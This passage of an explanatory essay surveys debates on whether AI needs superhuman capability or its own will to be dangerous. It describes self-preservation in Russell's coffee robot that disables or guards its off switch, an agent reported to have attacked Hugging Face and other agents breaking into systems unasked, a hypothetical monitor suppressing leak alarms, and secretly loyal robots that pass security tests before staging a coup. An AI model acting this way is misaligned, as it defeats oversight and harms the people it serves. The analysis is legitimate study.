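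In these examples "autonomy" means choosing one's own purposes. Etzioni also gives the example of a computer virus, which is unintelligent, yet dangerous because it copies itself from machine to machine. But a virus does not choose its purposes any more than AlphaGo does. It only acts without supervision, so the example shows that a machine can do damage without a will of its own.

Etzioni's calculator comparison has a similar weakness. A calculator performs one operation each time someone presses a key, but an AI agent told to cut a company's cloud bill may choose hundreds of operations itself. Such an agent does start making its own calculations, though for somebody else's purpose. The comparison therefore holds for the agent's goal but not for the steps it chooses to reach that goal, and the critics who replied to Etzioni and Brooks were mostly worried about those steps.

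### Pinker, LeCun and Zador on the drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) that people expect intelligent machines to want power because they project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and held that the goal itself comes from elsewhere: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He saw history's megalomaniacs as products of natural selection in one species of primate. He also found it telling that people who predict disaster rarely imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems and with no desire to dominate anyone.

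Pinker describes motivation as a kind of feedback and control, which engineers could in principle build. He doubts that anyone will pay for a full copy of the human mind, because a useful machine doesn't need one. Inventing the car did not require copying the horse, and a device for predicting epidemics does not need to attract a mate. If a machine did have goals, he expects its designers to add safeguards with the same common sense that engineers applied to table saws and space heaters. He thought they would have time because, as he saw it in 2015, AI was progressing very slowly.

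The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, developed the evolutionary part of this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They wrote that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". People associate the two, they argued, because intelligence helped humans' often violent ancestors gain rank and leave offspring. In their view, AI systems have no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

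In their Scientific American essay, Zador and LeCun support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude from such cases that dominance correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence. These examples are enough to show that intelligence can exist without a drive for power, but they don't rule out training producing a similar drive by another route, because these animals did not become intelligent by being trained to complete tasks.

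### The argument they share

Brooks, Etzioni, Pinker, LeCun and Zador differ in emphasis, but all of them accept something like this argument:

1. A machine will harm people against their wishes only if it wants something that they do not.
2. Wanting does not come with intelligence, so a machine can become more intelligent without coming to want anything.
3. Nobody has yet built a machine that wants anything.
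4. So machines do not yet pose this danger, however intelligent they are.

The conclusion follows from the first and third steps alone. The second is meant to answer an obvious objection, that machines will begin to want things as they become more intelligent, making the third step false without anyone intending it.

Brooks relies most on the third step. He thinks volition in the full sense is a separate engineering problem that people have barely begun to solve. Etzioni relies on the second, and uses AlphaGo to show that one system can have great ability and almost no autonomy. Pinker, LeCun and Zador also rely on the second, and add an explanation of why humans have both. None of them spends long on the first step, perhaps because it seems too obvious to need defending.

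It is the weakest of the three, because "want" has to keep the same meaning throughout. If wanting requires feelings, the third step is plausible, but the first is doubtful, since an unfeeling machine might do harm by pursuing a goal very effectively. If wanting only means choosing actions to bring about an outcome, the first step is much more plausible, but the third is false. Chess programs already chose actions this way on a small scale in 2014, and a system that plans how to cut a company's costs does so on a larger one. The argument succeeds only if some sense of "want" makes both the first and third steps true. The best candidate is having a goal that nobody intended, but a defender of the second step would then have to show that such goals do not arise by accident in training.

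### Russell on obedience to the wrong goal

Stuart Russell, who named the gorilla problem, attacked the first step. Replying to Brooks and others in 2014, he wrote that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". By quality he meant an action's expected score on a utility function, a formula for ranking outcomes that a human designer presumably supplies. If the designer left something out of the formula, a machine could make excellent decisions by this measure and still do great harm.

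MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* quotes his reason. When a system optimizes a function of n variables, and its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose that a farm's irrigation system can draw up to 100 units of water from a river. Drawing w units produces a harvest worth 10√w, and each unit drawn costs people downstream 1. The value to everyone is then

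10√w − w

The net gain is greatest at w = 25, where the harvest is worth 50 and the loss downstream is 25. But if the designer tells the system to maximize the harvest and forgets the people downstream, it will draw all 100 units. The harvest doubles to 100, the loss rises to 100, and the net gain is zero. The system empties the river because its objective gives no value to water left there, not because it hates anyone or disobeys. A more intelligent system would empty the river more efficiently.

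Russell made the same point in a 2015 contribution to Edge, an online magazine, writing that being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions. He complained that AI researchers treat choosing the goal as someone else's job, and that when a machine does something terrible, they say its decisions were fine and only the utility function was wrong. He proposed that machines should learn what people value by watching them, and stay unsure enough about those values to ask before doing anything serious.

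Russell's reply shows that an assigned goal can be enough for a machine to cause harm, even if it has no will of its own. But the irrigation system still chooses its actions to bring about an outcome, so he does not show that a machine with no goal would be dangerous.

### Whether anyone had predicted malevolence

Rob Bensinger, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2015, complained that the sceptics were attacking a position no serious thinker held. Brooks had written of AI that would be "intentionally evil to us". The philosopher John Searle, reviewing Bostrom's book, had argued that a malicious machine would need real malice, and therefore consciousness. Bensinger thought both were picturing a film plot in which a computer becomes more human as it becomes more intelligent, develops pride or resentment, and rebels. In Bostrom's scenario, machines become better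 at planning and scientific reasoning because these skills are useful, and a powerful planner then treats people as resources or competition. Bostrom had explicitly left open whether such a machine would be conscious.

Bensinger's best illustration responds to Searle's remark that Deep Blue did not really play chess because it was not conscious of anything. He imagines a person trapped on a human-sized chessboard, where a robotic knight controlled by Deep Blue may crush them. That person would care which outcomes the program tends to bring about and how good it is at this, not whether it is truly playing chess. He also cites a real case in which efficient software did something nobody had intended. In 2012, faulty trading software made millions of automatic decisions in forty-five minutes and cost its owner, Knight Capital, $440 million.

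The complaint describes Bostrom's argument accurately but is a little unfair to Brooks, who never mentioned Bostrom. Brooks said he was answering articles in the mainstream press and famous people from outside the field, and he took his examples from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films. Malevolent machines were a large part of the public discussion, and Musk had described AI as "summoning the demon". Brooks was right that there was little reason to expect such machines, but that does not refute Bostrom's argument.

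In reply to Pinker, Bensinger of MIRI agrees that a very intelligent machine could have almost any final goal. But he argues that it does not follow that its instrumental goals would vary as much, because money, energy and continued existence are useful for nearly everything. A machine whose only goal was to calculate more digits of pi would still have a use for more computers.

Much of the dispute was about dates. In 2016 Etzioni asked leading researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5 per cent of those who replied chose "more than 25 years". He called this "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about threats. Bostrom had, and more than half of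 his respondents gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was no less worried about AI.

Dafoe and Russell argued that the risk comes from deploying an optimization process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, with consequences that may be unpredictable and irreversible. In his response, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom, and left the remaining differences to be settled with time, but he did not address Dafoe and Russell's argument.

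### The robot that fetches coffee

LeCun responded to Russell's argument in a 2019 public exchange about his essay with Zador. The Next Web (2019) reported that the debate centered on instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different final goals will adopt the same instrumental ones, such as staying switched on. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the text.

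Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. He modeled this as a Markov decision process, in which a decision-maker chooses actions that lead, with certain probabilities, to states with certain rewards. If fetching coffee earns a reward of 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1 in 100, leaving the person alone earns 0.99 on average and pressing the button earns 1. The best policy is to press the button, however small the chance of being switched off. The robot does this because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off, even though it has no survival instinct or wish for power.

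LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a robot without safeguards, any more than they would build a car without brakes. If hurting a person subtracts 100 from the robot's reward, pressing the button is worth −99, so the robot leaves the person alone. Designers could add penalties for other bad behaviour as they noticed it. As a last resort, a second machine built only to stop the first would win, because specialized machines beat general ones. He added that the robot's interest in survival ends once it has delivered the coffee.

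Zador objected that killing people would rarely be a robot's best strategy if they could fight back, and that an all-powerful robot would have many alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. In the example with numbers, guarding the switch harms nobody and carries no penalty, so it is again worth 1, which again beats 0.99. LeCun's penalty for hurting people doesn't rule out this solution, and the designer would have to anticipate it to penalize it too.

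Russell and LeCun both used Facebook, where LeCun worked, as an example. LeCun said the company had stopped maximizing clicks when it saw the effects. Russell took this as proof that competent people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. Each has a point, since the company had chosen badly but was able to correct the choice because the ranking software did nothing to prevent it. Facebook's experience is little evidence of what would happen with a system that could resist correction, which would be a harder case.

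The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who was moderating, concluded that the disagreement came down to whether people can get machines' goals right. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success and that Russell would not. By this point, LeCun had stopped relying on machines having no wants and was instead predicting, perhaps correctly, that engineers will specify those wants well and keep the power to change them.

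### The same premise as a warning

If autonomy makes AI dangerous, then people who build autonomous machines are creating the danger. Etzioni drew this conclusion about weapons in his 2017 lecture. He called a weapon that can fly halfway around the world and kill someone without a human decision "the stuff of nightmares", and said that the problem was its autonomy, since a more intelligent weapon might spare civilians. Lanier disagreed. He imagined cheap assassination drones and argued that it would make little difference whether terrorists or an AI sent them out, because the drones do the harm.

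Etzioni also wanted every AI system to have an "impregnable" off switch, which seems unnecessary if AI is like a calculator. His own example shows why he wanted one. He asks an assistant to reduce the use of his hard drive, and it deletes a dataset that took years to assemble, along with every copy of a funding proposal. The assistant obeys him but lacks the common sense to know what would count as harm. This is the same problem as in Russell's irrigation example, even though Etzioni's main argument was that tools without a will are safe.

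Others have since argued for restricting autonomy. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He proposes that developers build powerful tools that do not combine all three. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as they give a system more control. Bengio now works on AI designed to have no agency.

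A rule based only on autonomy would permit the question-answering superintelligence that the Statement on Superintelligence would ban. Such a rule also relies on a weaker version of the volition claim than Brooks's, because regulators could limit what a system may access and how long it acts without approval without deciding whether it wants anything.

### Brooks's timetable and LeCun's new machines

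Even in 2014, Brooks's confidence about dates was hard to reconcile with his evidence. He cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found that experts did no better than anyone else, and concluded that "no one knows". But he then told readers to relax because malevolent AI was centuries away. Sotala replied that if nobody knows, human-level AI might come soon or might take a long time. Russell liked to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

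Twelve of the thirty years in Brooks's forecast have passed. Nobody can measure a lizard's intentionality, but he also offered the Roomba as a standard, and the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 pursued an outcome far more flexibly than a Roomba does. Brooks, a roboticist, expected a dangerous machine to need a grasp of the physical world, but an agent without a body can attack a computer network using only code. His forecast has held up better for robots. In The French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), LeCun points out that there are still no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere. Nothing since 2014 has shown that any machine is malevolent or sentient, so the most sweeping part of Brooks's forecast still stands.

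LeCun, who left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, remains sceptical about today's AI. In March he told an Indian audience that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, will never lead to superintelligence and cannot match the intelligence of a cat, according to ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026). The French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun Pushes Back on AGI Hype at India AI Summit* (2026) reports that he described AI as a tool that amplifies people, much as Brooks did in 2014.

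But LeCun now sounds unlike Brooks on two points. The French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* reports that he considers language models "intrinsically unsafe", and Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports him saying that different designs could reach human level within five to ten years. Those designs would learn how the world works and plan their actions "so as to fulfill an objective", as a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* puts it. He expects built-in guardrails to make them safe, and compares the task to making aircraft safe.

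LeCun therefore intends to build goal-directed machines soon. If he succeeds, the argument that machines are safe because they pursue no goals will not apply to them. Their safety will depend on whether the objective and the guardrails are right, which is what he and Russell disagreed about in 2019.

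## The case that AI can be dangerous without either

A machine can have exactly the objective its owner intended and still do great harm if the owner is a criminal or a would-be dictator. Some writers therefore think that the capability claim and the volition claim are both about the wrong threshold. They argue that the harm depends mostly on what people use AI for and how much they come to rely on it, and that it could be very large even if no machine surpasses people or wants anything.

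### A grid of capability and will

An AI system can have high or low capability, with or without a will, which gives four combinations. A will here means a goal that nobody intended the system to have.

| | No goal of its own | A goal of its own |
|---|---|---|
| **Below human ability** | Criminals use a program that imitates faces and voices to trick a company into paying them | A system that monitors a chemical plant has learned to keep the alarm panel green, and suppresses warnings of a leak |
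| **Above human ability** | A superintelligence obediently plans its owner's seizure of a country | A superintelligence takes over power stations for a project of its own and stops people from switching it off |

People who accept only the capability claim will look for danger in the bottom row, and those who accept only the volition claim will look in the right-hand column, so neither group has a reason to look at the top left. But a fraud is a modest harm compared with human extinction, so people who hold the third view have to show that something much worse could happen in that cell.

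Academic researchers have paid little attention to how AI could be dangerous without superior intelligence or a will of its own. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. They found that many of the papers define an uncontrollable AI by its consciousness, sentience or similar inner states, and that few consider infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They want researchers to focus less on the worst conceivable outcome and more on how AI is embedded in society. Their search terms partly explain the result, because a search for "rogue AI" mostly finds papers about AI that turns against human control. They also ran the search in September 2024, before some of the main work on other kinds of AI danger was published.

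### People who misuse obedient systems

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the company's finance chief. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call, recognized the finance chief and several colleagues, and paid out about HK$200 million (US$25 million) in fifteen transfers. Hong Kong police said that everyone else on the call was an AI-generated imitation. The software that produced the faces was not intelligent enough to run a finance department, and it had no goals of its own.

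Tom Davidson and two colleagues describe a far larger danger of the same kind in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize a country has always needed soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry on governing, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. Bostrom gave this as one reason governments with a military advantage hold back. If obedient machines did the work of the soldiers and officials, a very small group, or even one person, could seize a country.

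Davidson and his colleagues consider several ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace human personnel with AI systems loyal only to the leader. The head of an AI company could secretly build such loyalty into military robots, which would pass the army's security tests and carry out the coup after deployment. Or a few officials could keep the best AI to themselves and use its superhuman skill at strategy, hacking and weapons design. They propose remedies including audits for secret loyalties and a rule that governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

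None of these coups needs a machine with a will. The secretly loyal robot is a borderline case, since the army that bought it didn't intend its goal, but the person who built it did. How much intelligence a coup needs depends on the method. The officials with exclusive access rely on AI with superhuman ability, and Davidson and his colleagues are mainly concerned with AI that is more broadly capable than people. But a robot that guards a television station only has to do the job about as well as a soldier and be more likely to follow orders.

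### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control without anyone planning it. The paper starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures mostly give people roughly what they want. They do so partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

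Their example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, hauliers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest, and customers can pay for it mainly because they also do useful work. In the United States, consumers account for around 70 per cent of spending, and workers have received around 60 per cent of national income for more than a century. If AI does the work instead, the money no longer goes mainly to workers, and businesses have less reason to produce what workers want.

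Competition would push companies to hand decisions to machines, which are faster and cheaper, because a company that keeps people in charge of every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Employers have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software. And once people expect AI to replace workers in an occupation, fewer of them will train for it, which makes the replacement more likely.

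Governments could step in, but AI would change their incentives too. A state funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens' work less, so it has less reason to represent them. Companies that profit from replacing people can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues expect people's loss of influence in each area to reinforce their losses in the others.

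People might not notice that they are losing control of the economy, because they could be getting richer. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while the share of spending that people control falls from 100% to 20%. People can then buy twice as much as before, but machines or automated companies decide how the other 80% is spent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. The researchers think this could end in human extinction "without any coordinated power-seeking" by machines.

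An obvious objection is that people have predicted the end of work since the first looms, yet labour's share of income has hardly moved. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may be able to do the complex ones as well. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but a person still has to decide which sum to do. If AI can make that decision too, the history of earlier machines is a poor guide to how AI will affect work.

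This answer makes the argument depend on capability after all. The machines have to be good enough at nearly everything, though they need not be superintelligent or even as good as people, since an employer may prefer a slightly worse worker at a tenth of the price. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while people were still needed to nurse the sick or repair power lines, those workers could strike.

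### Small failures that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which a superintelligence causes disaster in one overwhelming event, from accumulative risks, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. She argues that these smaller harms, which people usually treat as matters of ethics or social policy, could together amount to a catastrophe. She is replying to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had written that a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive moment.

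A shock that a healthy society would survive can then bring down a weakened one. Suppose a city has three independent safeguards against a blackout, each of which fails on one day in a hundred. All three will fail together on one day in a million, or about once every 2,700 years. If hacking, neglect and dependence on faulty software make each safeguard ten times more likely to fail, they will all fail together on one day in a thousand, or about once every 2.7 years. Each loss might look tolerable by itself, but together they make a blackout a thousand times more likely.

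*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of risk as unintentional and spread across many systems. Testing one AI model before release would therefore miss most of it. The paper concludes that much of the work would have to come later, in managing how AI enters society and making sure people can meet their basic needs.

However, harms accumulate only if they happen faster than people repair them. Banks change their procedures after a fraud, and engineers replace equipment after a blackout. Kasirzadeh's distinction shows that a catastrophe need not have a single cause, but judging how likely one is requires measuring how fast damage occurs and how fast people repair it.

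### Power rather than intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why intelligence might be the wrong thing to measure. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained under human control, and they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They divide intelligence into "capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). By power they mean the ability to change one's environment. Like Jebari and Lundborg's techne, this ability depends on tools as well as brains.

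Machines can also have either capability or power without the other. The faulty software that cost Knight Capital a fortune had hardly any intelligence, but it was allowed to trade. A brilliant system without access to money, machinery or a network could not do comparable damage. On this view, anyone worried about an AI system should ask what people have connected it to before asking how clever it is or what it wants.

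Narayanan and Kapoor mean this to be mostly reassuring. In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Before an invention has its effects, companies have to build products, workers have to learn to use them, and organizations and laws have to adapt. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system could not overcome many of the limits on its power by improving its own design, because those limits lie outside the system.

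The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the economy but not of safety in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). They replied the same month in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, conceding that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. They said they had always treated misuse as a separate risk, which depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders and on how well society can absorb attacks.

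Kapoor and Narayanan draw their evidence from computer security. For years, automated tools have found far more software flaws than any person could. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders used them too and had better access to the systems being tested, and computers became safer. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be painful. In the early days of internet attacks, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend money on protecting these institutions and systems than rely on keeping powerful AI out of the wrong hands. They estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones.

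Critics object that slow effects do not make a technology normal. *AI is not normal technology* calls the inference from "slow" to "normal" a non sequitur, since the effects may be gradual only at first. Yascha Mounk, interviewing Narayanan for *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, said that something on the scale of electricity seems "pretty abnormal" even if it takes decades.

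Kulveit and colleagues agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that power matters more than intelligence, but they reach the opposite conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on laws, professional duties and human supervisors to limit what AI can do. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken those limits, since the company with the fewest supervisors will have the lowest costs. These predictions can be tested by observing whether organizations keep people in charge when it is expensive to do so.

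Narayanan has also become more careful about the future. According to the 2025 guide, its central argument would hold even for self-improving AI, although a footnote says the argument is more likely to be wrong in that case. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, perhaps through recursive self-improvement. He still doubts that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

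### Steady progress without an explosion

The economics writer Noah Smith doubts that such a discontinuity is the right thing to argue about. In a November 2026 post on his blog, Noahpinion, he wrote that it is unclear why an intelligence explosion would be more dangerous than current progress, or how anyone would tell the two apart. By his account, AI had gone within three years from failing at simple addition to solving problems too hard for all human mathematicians combined, and nobody counted that as an explosion. At that rate, AI would be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, even if progress does not accelerate.

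Smith also argues that steady progress in a technology can have sudden effects. Businesses adopt a machine when it becomes worth the money, and productivity then rises quickly for a short time. He cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machinery, and calls the results "little local Singularities". Suppose a person does a job for $40, while the price of having a machine do it halves each year, from $100 to $50 to $25. The price falls at a constant rate, but employers have no reason to switch until the third year.

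This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's decades-long timeline if different industries reach the threshold at different times. But it does not show that steady progress is as dangerous as an intelligence explosion, because workers and governments can prepare for changes that come one industry at a time over twenty years, and could hardly prepare for the same changes in a month. In an earlier Noahpinion post, Smith himself observed that people were still driving to work and collecting their pay much as before, despite AI's rapid progress.

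Smith's second reason for setting the explosion aside is that nobody could do much about it. Halving the pace of research might delay it from 2032 to 2037, and he does not believe that governments could stop research completely. That is a reason to work on other problems, but it does not show that the explosion would be less dangerous than its critics say. Smith also expects superhuman AI with or without an explosion, so he drops only the explosion from the capability claim and does not support the idea that AI is dangerous at low levels of capability.

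### Whether people could recover

People who hold the capability claim can reply that society recovers from ordinary misuse and mismanagement, but nobody would recover from a hostile superintelligence. The Arup fraud fits the first part of this reply, since the company lost $25 million and continued operating.

It is less clearly true of a coup. Dictatorships often fall when soldiers stop obeying or workers stop working, and a ruler with an obedient machine workforce would have little to fear from either. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about whole societies. Even the worst past regimes depended on people, so people kept some influence, and a regime that could not feed them eventually collapsed. They argue that if institutions no longer need people, that protection disappears and the loss of influence is "effectively irreversible". Nobody can test this yet, but the argument does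 show that a slow harm can still be permanent. A gradual decline gives people time to react only if they keep the means to do so.

The other half of the reply, that superintelligence would make all these dangers worse, is surely right. A tyrant with a superintelligent adviser is more frightening than one with robot guards. But a tyrant could use robot guards to end a country's democracy before superintelligence exists, so AI can become dangerous before it is superintelligent. Capability still matters a great deal, because most of the routes to permanent harm require machines that can replace people in a wide range of work. Today's agents cannot yet do that, although they have already broken into computer systems nobody told them to attack.

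### Whether they are only human acts

Defenders of the volition claim respond instead that people commit frauds and coups, and that the machine is no more dangerous than a getaway car. They are right about blame. Their main prediction also stands, because an obedient robot army is not evidence that machines will rebel.

They usually draw the broader conclusion that people have little reason to fear AI as long as it wants nothing, but an obedient AI workforce would remove a would-be dictator's need for accomplices, which a getaway car does not do for a robber. Because the AI would let him act alone without any change in his character, anyone trying to prevent a coup would have to pay attention to the machines as well as to the man.

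The answer fails more completely for gradual disempowerment, because nobody intends the result. It resembles a bank run, in which each depositor sensibly withdraws money and together they cause a collapse that none of them wanted. A manager who replaces ten employees with software is making an ordinary business decision. Humans make all such decisions, but none of them is choosing the overall outcome, so none can be talked out of it. Kulveit and colleagues add that building AI systems that faithfully do what their designers want would not be enough to prevent it, since the designers face the same competition.

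Human misuse could also lead to the danger that the volition camp considers remote. A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup must trust AI systems to seize power and cannot easily have people monitor them. If those systems turned out to have goals of their own, the plotters would already have given them the weapons.

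## Does AI that improves AI lead to an intelligence explosion?

Noah Smith expects steady progress alone to produce superhuman AI, but an intelligence explosion would leave people much less time to respond. Good's and Chalmers's arguments for an explosion work only if each gain in intelligence brings a large enough gain in the ability to design the next system. We can calculate how large that gain must be with a simple model of research that economists also use for other technologies. Since November 2026 there has also been some evidence from inside an AI company.

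### The loop as a growth model

Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do. If programmers find a way to get the same results with half the computing, S doubles. Let R be research input, the amount of work that goes into improving the software, whether people or machines do it. Then

growth rate of S = c · R^a · S^(−b)

where c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra research helps. If a is 1, doubling the research doubles the growth rate. If researchers duplicate each other's work, a is lower. The exponent b measures how quickly good ideas run out. If b is 1, doubling S halves the growth rate, unless research increases to make up for it.

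As long as people do all the research, research effort R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If R doubles at regular intervals, S eventually grows at a steady rate too, doubling a/b times each time R doubles. The ratio r = a/b is called the returns to research.

When AI does the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so R doubles whenever S does. The growth rate then varies as S^(a−b). If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the number of researchers, and progress slows down.

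Suppose b is 1 and a is 1.2. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long. Infinitely many doublings would then take only about 7.7 times as long as the first, because that is the sum of 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² and so on. If a is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

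| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length of the tenth doubling** | 3.5 years | 1 year | 3.4 months |
| **Time to a thousandfold gain (ten doublings)** | 20 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |
| **Time to a millionfold gain (twenty doublings)** | 101 years | 20 years | 7.2 years |

No real software would become infinitely good, so the last column can only describe growth until some limit takes over. Even in that column, growth is fairly slow in the early years. The first column is less reassuring than it looks, because the loop slows down but never stops, and a lot depends on how fast it starts. If the first doubling takes a month, a thousandfold gain takes 20 months even when r is 0.8, which is too fast for most legislatures to keep up with.

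### Computing power for experiments

The model so far assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. But researchers have to test their ideas, often by training an AI model. That takes chips, which companies can't copy the way they copy software.

One way to allow for this is to make research input R depend equally on labour L and computing power for experiments C, so that R = √(L × C). If labour doubles and the chips stay the same, R rises only by a factor of 1.41. More generally, R rises as S^k, where k is 1 if better software brings a proportional increase in research and 0 if it brings none. The loop then accelerates only if r × k is above 1, so when k is one half, r has to be above 2. With k at one half and r at 1.2, the value that produced an explosion in the table, each doubling would take 1.32 times as long as the last.

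A stricter bottleneck would stop the acceleration whatever the value of r. Suppose a research project takes six days of thinking and programming and four days of waiting for test results. Even if AI reduces the six days to nothing, the project still takes four, so research is at most two and a half times as fast. R can't rise beyond that point, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

People who expect an explosion can reply that the four days are not fixed. A better researcher picks more promising experiments and learns more from small ones, and more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. These are reasons to expect k to be above zero, but they don't show that it is close to 1.

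### Ideas that get harder to find

The computer scientist Toby Walsh expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but doubted that an intelligence explosion would follow. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) observed that AI systems had mostly shown diminishing returns, with easy gains at first and much harder ones later. He pointed out that a system could keep improving itself forever and still level off if each gain were half the last. He also cited the "complexity brake" of Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who argued that every advance in understanding the mind requires more specialized knowledge than the one before.

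In Walsh's example, returns diminish much faster than in the growth model with an r of 0.8, where progress slows but S still eventually passes any level. Walsh offers the halving only as a possibility, but the philosopher David Thorstad has evidence from other fields that returns do diminish. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while the growth of crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

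His example from computing is Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years. Research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry kept up that pace only by doing far more research.

The growth model suggests that an explosion is possible despite this fall in research productivity. Capacity doubled about 21 times in 43 years, while research increased eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore produced about five doublings of capacity, which makes r about 5. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, and twice the capacity had meant twice the research, progress would have exploded even though ideas were getting harder to find. A fall in research productivity shows that r is below 1 only if it is steep compared with the progress that the research produces.

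This calculation doesn't establish r for AI software, where good ideas might run out much sooner than they did in chip-making. Estimating r for software requires knowing how much research effort the leading companies put in and how much their algorithms improved, and the companies treat both as trade secrets.

### Whether better AI does better research

Under Moore's law, hardware capacity doubles every two years, which multiplies it by about 33 million over fifty years. Thorstad also asks in what sense machines could have become 33 million times more intelligent over the same period. If intelligence rises much more slowly than capacity, the r of 5 for chips greatly exaggerates what a loop of chips designing chips would achieve. In the model, this means k is small, because each doubling of the technology adds little to research.

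The objection is weaker for software that can already do research. Making such software twice as efficient allows twice as many copies to run on the same chips, even if no copy is any cleverer. But the objection still applies to the claim that each copy will become cleverer at the same rate.

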